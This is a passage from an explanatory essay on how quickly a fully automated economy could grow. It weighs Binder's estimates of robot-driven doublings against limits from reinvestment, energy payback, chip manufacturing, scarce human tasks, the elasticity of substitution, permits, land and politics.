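The stock of machines grows by 10 percent in the first year, 26 percent in the second and 61 percent in the third. Growth is slower at first because there are few machines for making machines, even though the robots work just as fast in the first year as in the third.

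Binder models the same process with 71 real industries. In the model, a planner chooses what each industry builds, keeps household consumption at today's level and leaves foreign trade unchanged. Binder measures progress by the output of utilities, mainly electricity, because every industry needs energy and utilities are the slowest of the essential industries to expand. Utilities are slow because they are already large and need a lot of capital for each dollar of output, whereas machinery and metals start small and double within months.

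| Utilities output | Plants keep current hours | Plants run day and night |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 4.3 years | 2.4 years |
| Second doubling | 1.9 more years | 1.4 more years |
| Third doubling | 1.5 more years | 1.1 more years |

Making the robots free would shorten the first doubling only from 4.3 years to 4.1. Night shifts save almost two years because they immediately give the few existing machine makers more capacity. This part of the gain comes directly from labor, provided the machine makers can get enough castings and steel.

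These times leave out construction delays and hold consumption constant. Without delays, the share of output that the planner reinvests passes 60 percent by the second year and approaches 90 percent by the fourth. Binder doubts that any real economy would hold consumption down for that long, so he also tries lower limits on reinvestment, with plants running day and night. The table gives the time for utilities to double once:

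| Largest share of output reinvested | No delay | Half-year delay | One-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 2.6 years | 4.3 years | 5.8 years |
| 30 percent | 3.8 years | 5.3 years | 6.7 years |

He considers four to five years most plausible. With half of output reinvested and a half-year delay, the second doubling takes another 2.3 years, about half as long as the first. The electricity figures in Binder's shorter article follow the same pattern. But 50 percent is a high reinvestment rate, above even China's during its boom, and at 30 percent the first doubling takes a year longer.

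Converting existing capital saves a few months at most, even if the planner can recover an unrealistically large share of its value. Much of that capital is housing, which cannot be turned into factories, and people still need most of the rest. Conversion did far more for American war production, which needed only certain products.

Binder also starts from the point when full automation is already available. Investors might take time to respond, and the first robot builders would still be learning. But companies may expand machinery production before full automation, as they already do for data centers.

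### How much would people reinvest?

Even after the transition, people would consume some of the output. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how much with a standard formula from growth theory, named after the economist Frank Ramsey:

g = (r − d)/η

Here r is the growth rate if the economy reinvests everything, d is the rate at which people discount the future, and η measures how quickly additional consumption loses value as people get richer. If r is 0.59, d is 0.10 and η is 1.5, growth is 0.33 and the economy doubles in just over two years. Binder's illustration gives a similar growth rate of 0.32.

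Most estimates of η lie between 1 and 2, which implies reinvesting between half and all of output when d is small. No modern country reinvests that much for long. Economists estimated η from choices people made when incomes grew by a few percent a year, and Binder himself writes that there is no good reason to trust any particular model of saving during such rapid change.

His other argument concerns competition between countries. If two equal countries can grow at 0.80 a year and one reinvests everything while the other reinvests half, the first produces more than twice as much after two years. A government that fears its neighbor might therefore keep ordering factories long after its citizens have all the goods they want. This political prediction is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the production data.

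The timing of the first doubling depends surprisingly little on how much the rest of the economy invests at the start. In a simpler model, an automated sector reinvests all its output and receives another 13 percent of national output from outside, roughly the share that now goes into physical capital. Total output doubles in about five years. If the outside share is 0.1 percent, doubling still takes only about twelve years, because the automated sector soon grows mainly by its own reinvestment. This result requires the sector's owners to reinvest everything throughout that period.

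### Energy payback

Building power plants takes energy. The energy payback time, T, is the time a power plant needs to produce as much energy as people used to build it, including mining and transport. Even if all that energy went into building more power plants, the energy supply could grow no faster than

g = 1/T

The energy limit on growth is the delay equation with L = 0, counted in energy instead of dollars. *The AI Industrial Explosion* finds that if an economy ran entirely on electricity from today's solar panels, the panels would take about 1.6 years to generate the energy used to build them, so energy could not grow faster than 0.64 a year. The economy as a whole could grow at only 0.48, because it also has to build everything else. The comparable rate with fossil fuels is 1.15, because today's power plants and oil wells take only four to six weeks to produce the energy used to build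 them.

Binder also calculated growth for several power sources from their projected costs in 2030. Plants run day and night in each case, and nothing has a construction delay:

| Power source | Growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Today's fossil-based supply | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Solar without storage | 0.68 | 12 months |
| Wind | 0.65 | 13 months |
| Nuclear | 0.50 | 17 months |
| Solar with four hours of batteries | 0.45 | 18 months |

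Moving from fossil fuels to solar with batteries reduces the growth rate by 43 percent here, compared with 58 percent in the payback calculation, so the size of the reduction is uncertain. Four hours of battery storage would also not last the night. Factories could shut down after dark, but they would then lose the extra working hours that robots made possible. With an average delay of 0.3 years, the delay equation gives a growth rate of about 0.40 per year instead of 0.45, which means a doubling time of 21 months. Binder likewise expects an economy without fossil fuels to double in "closer to two years than one."

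An economy could grow faster for a while by burning the remaining fossil fuels. Binder estimates that about 1,500 billion barrels of recoverable oil remain and that doubling the capital stock would take 700 to 1,000 billion, including fuel burned along the way. A second doubling would need more oil than would then be left. Gas could last for about three doublings and coal for longer, but burning coal on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate. Fossil fuels would therefore limit the first doubling mainly if governments restricted their use.

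Better solar technology could remove most of the energy limit. Today's panels are heavy because they must last for decades. Binder designs a thin plastic film that lasts only one year. It contains two layers of perovskite, a light-absorbing material that can be made into very thin cells. Robots would unroll the film on the ground and staple it down. With batteries and a 1,000-kilometer transmission line, the system would generate as much energy as it took to build in about ten days.

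The factories that make the film, cables and batteries also take energy to build. In a fast-growing economy, those factories are young and have made few products over which to spread that energy. Binder combines the two costs in one equation, with time measured in days:

1/g = 10.4 + 154 × g

The first number is the payback time without the factories, and the second term adds the factories' share, which rises with the growth rate. The solution is a growth rate of 0.054 a day, which means doubling every 13 days, or every 16 days with manufacturing and construction delays.

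This limit applies only to energy and is not a forecast. Manufacturers do not yet make such perovskite cells at scale, and tests of a key battery catalyst have lasted only hundreds of hours. The design would also use up known reserves of iodine and cesium at about 100 terawatts, five to six times the world's current power use, unless engineers found other sources or materials. The limit is good evidence that energy need not hold growth to one doubling every two years forever, but it is of little use for predicting the first few years, when companies would have to build power plants with existing technology.

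### Can chip production keep up?

Robots and data centers also need chips. In *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*, a Samsung engineer explains why chip supply may grow slowly. Even if capable humanoid robots appeared tomorrow, the engineer expects capacity for advanced chips to grow by 17 to 18 percent a year over the next two to three years, compared with 14 percent without the robots. At 18 percent, capacity doubles in a little over four years.

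One reason is the supply of lithography machines, which print the circuits. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the kind needed for the most advanced chips. Each machine costs about $300 million and takes seven to nine months to assemble and install. ASML's suppliers of precision parts would have to expand too.

New chip factories also take one to two years to reach an acceptable yield, the share of chips that work. A silicon wafer passes through thousands of steps over several months, and a small change in one step can cause a defect hundreds of steps later. AI could analyze the defects quickly, but testing a fix would still require waiting for the next wafers. Factories can test many settings at once, which reduces the number of testing rounds but doesn't shorten each round.

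The engineer concludes that robots would add little because advanced chip factories already run automatically except for maintenance and repair. This reasoning leaves out the firms that make lenses, mirrors and machine parts. The engineer also calls the growth estimate "ultimately a guess."

In *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt argue that a shortage of skilled people will be the main limit on chip production over the next decade. The Samsung engineer, however, thinks companies could train enough technicians fairly quickly. If Negele and colleagues are right, AI that could do the specialists' work would ease the shortage, though chip production would still have to wait for machines and wafers.

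TSMC's caution about investment may explain part of the current chip shortage. In Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*, the head of TSMC, the leading maker of advanced chips, says cloud companies have secured their power supplies and now see TSMC's chips as their bottleneck. Stratechery attributes the shortage to TSMC's capital spending. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* estimates that Nvidia turned about $6 billion of TSMC's factory costs into $200 billion of revenue in 2025. Customers could pay for much more capacity, but higher spending now would not produce working factories for several years.

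Binder, posting as djbinder, answers that chips are only a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, so the economy can compensate for long lead times by building more capacity in advance. Suppose the economy doubles every year and a chip factory takes two years to become useful. Companies must then start four times as much chip capacity as they would without the delay. If chip factories would otherwise take 2 percent of investment, they now take 8 percent, which is affordable.

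This answer works well once growth is steady, but less well for the first few years, because ASML and its suppliers cannot immediately build four times as many machines. Binder replies that he is asking how fast an economy could grow after arranging its industries for growth, while the Samsung engineer is asking what today's factories could do in two or three years. Binder has not investigated in detail whether chips would slow the transition.

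The number of advanced chips that robots need is extremely uncertain. *The AI Industrial Explosion* assumes that a server with eight AI chips can do the thinking of about 30 people at once. Ten million robots working around the clock would then need 2.7 million chips, about 27 times as many as the first Colossus data center had when it opened. But estimates of the computing power needed to match a human brain span a factor of 10,000. If robots needed 100 times as much computing power as the paper assumes, ten million of them would need 270 million chips. Chipmakers could produce some of these with older lithography machines, but those chips would use more electricity for the same computing.

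Since 2024, AI computing has grown much faster than chip factories have expanded, partly because of better designs and presumably also because AI companies have taken a larger share of the factories' output. Growth from taking a larger share ends once AI companies use nearly all of the output, so the recent pace doesn't settle the question.

### Possible and likely

None of these calculations gives the probability of rapid growth, which also depends on how much the robots' owners reinvest and what governments allow. Vasco Grilo wrote when reposting Moorhouse's interview that Binder's analyses "say very little about its likelihood."

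Binder argues that the explosion would be hard to prevent. He expects slow adoption to delay it by a few years at most, and he thinks regulation in one country would move the factories elsewhere, because an automated economy "could be built almost anywhere." But no single country has the whole chip supply chain today. As long as the most advanced chips depend on ASML's machines, a few governments could slow the expansion far beyond their borders.

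## The argument that the scarcest input sets the pace

Binder's growth rates depend on machines being able to do every job in the supply chain. Many economists who think AI will change a great deal still expect slow growth, because they think this is probably decades away. They argue that production requires many different tasks, and that the ones people still do will hold back the rest, however fast machines improve.

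Proponents of this argument use computers as their best example. Jones notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that he carries 100 million times as many transistors in his pocket as he could have in the early 1970s. Yet average American income has kept growing about 2 percent a year, as it has for 150 years. Computers' share of national income fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent recently. If computing could easily replace other inputs, companies would have spent a growing share of their money on it as it became cheaper.

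### Jones and Tonetti's model

Jones and Tonetti describe production as a fixed list of tasks, all of them essential. Either a person or a machine can do each task, and a company switches to the machine when it becomes cheaper. The two cost the same at the moment of the switch, so the savings come only later, as machines improve faster than people. If a machine's cost falls by 3.6 percent a year relative to a worker's, after 20 years the task costs about half what it would with a worker.

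To measure past automation, they had ChatGPT list 100 to 150 tasks for each sector and judge how far companies had automated each one in each decade. By this count, machines did a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. Combined with official productivity data, this implies that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. If companies had automated no further tasks after 1950 and only improved the machines they already used, the economy would have lost at least 87 percent of its growth in total factor productivity, because better machines for the same tasks soon stop helping much.

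These measurements depend heavily on ChatGPT's answers. If the true pace of automation was half ChatGPT's estimate, the lower bound on machines' yearly advantage shrinks from 3.6 points to 0.1. The 87 percent figure also depends on how easily one task can substitute for another. In January 2026 Jones and Tonetti assumed easier substitution and got 134 percent, which would mean that everything else combined had made the economy less productive.

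Jones and Tonetti then simulate the future, letting automation speed up research, which leads to more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than they would be with constant growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 percent by 2040, or 13 percent in a later version. Incomes then become infinite around 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks. If they must, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people improve, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.5 percent a year.

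Whether growth explodes in the model depends on a number that they approximate as

Φ ≈ [ℓ + x/(1 − σ)] / g

Here ℓ is how fast people improve at their tasks (0.5 percent a year), x is the share of the remaining human tasks that companies automate each year, and g is the growth rate at the start (3 percent, including population growth). The elasticity σ, explained below, is 0.3. Growth explodes if Φ is above 1. The historical automation rate of 1.7 percent, used in the slow forecast, puts Φ just under 1, so slightly faster automation would eventually lead to explosive growth. The computer industry's rate of 4 percent puts Φ at about 2.

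Simulated growth is also much slower because Jones and Tonetti fix investment at 20 percent of output. Capital starts at 2.5 years of output, so investment adds 20/2.5 = 8 percent to the capital stock each year. Since 5 percent wears out, capital grows by 3 percent. At the same ratio of capital to output, an economy that invested 60 percent of its output would expand its capital by 19 percent a year. Most of the speed in Binder's estimate comes from reinvesting more, which the fixed investment rate rules out.

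### If people still do one task in 20

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces another. If the relative price of one input falls by 1 percent, companies increase their use of it relative to the other by about σ percent. At an elasticity of zero, companies use the inputs in fixed proportions, as in Binder's tables. Trammell and Korinek's formula is also a constant-elasticity production function, with σ = 1/(1 − ρ), so the earlier example with ρ = −1 had an elasticity of 0.5.

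Suppose people will always do 5 percent of tasks and machines do the rest:

Y = [0.05 × H^((σ−1)/σ) + 0.95 × M^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

H is how much people get done on each of their tasks, and M is how much machines get done on each of theirs. Both start at 1, which makes output, Y, equal to 1. At an elasticity of 0.5 the formula becomes

Y = 1 / (0.05/H + 0.95/M)

If machines do ten times as much work and people do the same amount as before, output rises 6.9-fold. If machines do 100 times as much, it rises 16.8-fold. However much machines do, output can't rise more than 20-fold unless people also do more. At other elasticities (σ) below 1, the ceiling is H × 20^(σ/(1−σ)), where H is the amount of work people do relative to before.

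The ceiling also depends on what happens to the workers whose jobs machines take. If workers start out spread evenly over all tasks and everyone moves into the remaining 5 percent, each of those tasks gets 20 times as many people:

| Elasticity | Highest output if no workers move | Highest output if all displaced workers move |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 times | 400 times |
| 0.25 | 2.7 times | 54 times |
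| 0 | No increase | 20 times |

An economy doubling every year would reach a 2.7-fold ceiling in 17 months, a 20-fold ceiling in a little over four years, and a 400-fold ceiling in more than eight.

Some of the most striking results in the economists' case don't account for workers moving to other jobs. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if machines did all office and other mental work with infinite productivity, output would rise by less than a fifth at an elasticity of 0.3. That calculation leaves out what the displaced office workers could produce elsewhere. The simulations are a better version of the argument because they let workers move.

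### Evidence on the elasticity and on moving workers

Most estimates of the elasticity between capital and labor fall below 1. Jones and Tonetti cite a review of many studies that supports 0.3, and newer estimates of 0.4 to 0.7. They treat these as upper limits for the elasticity between tasks, because the estimates also reflect companies automating more tasks when wages rise. They used 0.5 in January 2026 and 0.3 in March, and Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) reports 0.2 in a later version. Nobody has measured the elasticity when one input becomes 20 or 100 times as plentiful as another, except perhaps for computers, whose falling share of income suggests a value below 1.

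The elasticity probably also rises with time. In 1942, a tank without treads was useless, so the elasticity between treads and the other parts was close to zero over a few weeks. Over a year or two, designers can often avoid a scarce part, as they did when they gave Liberty ships old-fashioned steam engines. If AI makes redesign cheaper, companies will find it easier to avoid tasks that only people can do.

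Workers have changed jobs on a huge scale before. Jones and Tonetti cite research by Caunedo and Keller, who find that better machinery was the main reason people left farming. American airframe plants increased their workforce 16-fold in three years. But some jobs take longer to learn, and an electrician needs four or five years of training. If robots could do everything except wiring, a shortage of electricians could last through several of Binder's doublings. AI that guides beginners through the work might shorten that training.

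People can also shift between tasks within a job. Jones recalls that in 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said we should stop training radiologists. There are more radiologists now than then, and they earn more, because they do more than read scans.

### Binder's reply

Binder relies on this movement of workers. If people still had to handle one task in 20, he argues, the workers freed from all the others could take it on, and production could grow 20-fold before it needed more people. By then, he expects, AI would probably have found a way to automate the last tasks too.

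The 20-fold figure holds at an elasticity of zero, the hardest case, only if the remaining tasks employ a twentieth of today's workers. Machines already do 81 percent of all tasks by Jones and Tonetti's count, which leaves 19 percent for people. If people kept 5 percent of all tasks, each remaining task would get 3.8 times as many people, and output could rise only 3.8-fold, just under two doublings. Binder's reply is therefore much stronger if the remaining tasks employ few people now than if they include most construction and repair work.

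Binder also argues that many of the jobs in the economists' examples have no bearing on industrial growth. Jones and Tonetti list comforting a patient with dementia, teaching kindergarten, negotiating a delicate deal, playing professional sports and rewiring a renovated building. Factories can multiply without more athletes or kindergarten teachers, though they do need wiring. Slow growth in services could still keep total output low. Suppose goods and personal services each make up half of consumption, with an elasticity of 0.5 between them. If goods production rises 100-fold and services stay the same, the total rises only

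1 / (0.5/100 + 0.5/1) = 1.98-fold

Industry could therefore expand explosively while measured consumption grows modestly. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) uses Jones's work to argue that AI's effect on total economic growth will look modest for years. Modest total growth would be weak evidence about how fast factories could multiply.

Bayesian Investor objects more broadly that the elasticity stops mattering once people no longer do the slowest tasks. In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth does explode if machines take over every task. But Bayesian Investor expects energy to be among the limits that remain, and the elasticity would still determine how much an energy shortage held back the rest of the economy. The larger disagreement is about timing. Bayesian Investor expects general-purpose robots to work as well as a typical person around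 2030 and growth to reach at least 30 percent a year by 2040. Jones and Tonetti instead extend a trend in which companies automate about 2 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. A robot that can learn most manual jobs would break that trend, because companies could automate many tasks at once.

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) points out that research in the model improves technology generally, whereas real companies would aim it at the tasks holding them back. The model also has no digital workers whose numbers grow through investment. Adding either feature would speed up growth in the model, though Coey admits that suggesting these changes is much easier than building a model that includes them.

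### Erdil and Besiroglu's review

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, examined nine objections to very fast growth. They call growth explosive if world output rises by more than 30 percent a year, enough to double it in about 2.6 years. Binder estimates a yearly doubling, so growth could be explosive by their definition and still be much slower than his estimate.

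One of their models lets the workforce grow through investment. If AI can do what workers do, growth exceeds 30 percent a year when

c ≤ 150,000 × s^(10/7)

where c is the cost in dollars of an AI system that does one worker's job, and s is the share of output that the economy invests. They put c at about $15,000, based on the price of computing hardware in 2023, which requires investing 20 percent of output. Adding one $30,000 robot per worker, at the price Binder assumes, raises the required share to 43 percent. For robots that cost $100,000 it would be 83 percent. Physical work therefore makes their result harder to reach unless robots are cheap or each replaces several workers. The formula also ignores wear.

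Erdil and Besiroglu find that many objections come without an estimate of how much growth they would allow. Output could grow quickly before reaching a limit, for example. If automation raised output 20-fold over ten years, growth would average 35 percent a year. Even a 2.7-fold increase over the same period would average 10 percent a year. Erdil and Besiroglu take regulation and physical bottlenecks more seriously. In 2023 they put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

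Erdil has been more cautious than many AI researchers about how soon this might happen. He once argued that AI would take several decades to transform the economy, because growth depends on broad automation and building up chip production and other capital. The essay *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit*, written by an engineer, questions whether capital must accumulate so slowly. It argues that equipment such as MRI scanners is expensive largely because skilled people make it in small numbers, so free skilled labor could make it much cheaper. Capital has historically grown more slowly than this might allow. South Korea's capital stock grew by about 13.2 percent a year at its fastest, which would double it in less than six years.

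### Coordination, permits, land and consent

AI could do much of the calculation that coordination requires. It could compare orders with supplies every hour and find where two projects need the same transformer, which the War Production Board lacked the staff to do. But it cannot make companies report their stocks honestly. Someone also has to choose between housing and power plants when there is too little steel for both. Jones makes a similar point about research, where computers do the mathematics but people decide which hypothesis to test. People could hand such choices to AI, but they may not want to.

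AI could shorten part of the wait for a permit. Suppose a power plant's permit takes 12 months: five for engineering and environmental studies, four in an official's queue and three for public comments that the law requires. If AI cut the studies and the queue to a combined one month, the permit would still take four months. Only lawmakers could shorten the comment period, and faster applications might lead to more lawsuits. A study that needs a year of observations at the site, such as a survey of migrating birds, would still take a year.

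Land differs from labor because nobody can make more of it or move it to where it is needed. If land accounted for 5 percent of costs and everything else became unlimited, the formula would again give a 20-fold ceiling at an elasticity of 0.5. The true ceiling could be far higher, because companies can build upwards or move to deserts. AI can find suitable sites and negotiate with thousands of owners at once, but it cannot make an owner sell. Governments can force a sale, but expansion then depends on political consent.

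Political consent depends most directly on human choice. Binder expects that a ban in one place would move the factories elsewhere and that countries without robots would fall far behind. Erdil and Besiroglu think that regulation could prevent explosive growth but would usually need lasting global cooperation. These obstacles make a permanent worldwide ban unlikely, but governments can slow growth without one. Each could limit how many power plants companies build per year, or tax the robots' output and spend the money on pensions. A country that expected to stay well ahead of its rivals might accept such limits.

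### A lower rate, a later start or a ceiling

People often call all of these limits "bottlenecks", although they affect growth in different ways. Suppose an economy could double every year from the day its robots are ready:

| Output relative to today after | 5 years | 10 years | 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further limit | 32 | 1,024 | 32,768 |
| Lower rate: doubling every two years | 5.7 | 32 | 181 |
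| Later start: five years' delay | 1 | 32 | 1,024 |
| Ceiling: 20 times today's output | 20 | 20 | 20 |

After ten years, the economy with the lower growth rate and the one with the later start are the same size, but after fifteen the late starter is almost six times as large. The economy with a ceiling is larger than both after five years and smaller than both after ten. Early growth figures alone would therefore not show which kind of limit an economy faced.

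The effect of an approval rule can depend on how often it applies. If a government takes five years to approve robot labor once, expansion starts later. If it takes an extra year to approve each finished factory, every round of investment is delayed and growth slows, as it does with construction delays. A fixed national cap on electricity use would eventually limit output, though companies could produce more under the cap by using power more efficiently.

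Jones and Tonetti's simulations mostly describe a late and gradual start, since growth explodes once machines can do the last tasks. Growth has a lasting limit only in the version where people must always do some tasks, and there output keeps rising slowly as people improve. Binder expects slow adoption to delay the start by a few years too. That delay would matter a lot to a country that started later than its rivals, because by his own figures, a country with a two-year lead would produce four times as much if its economy doubled every year.
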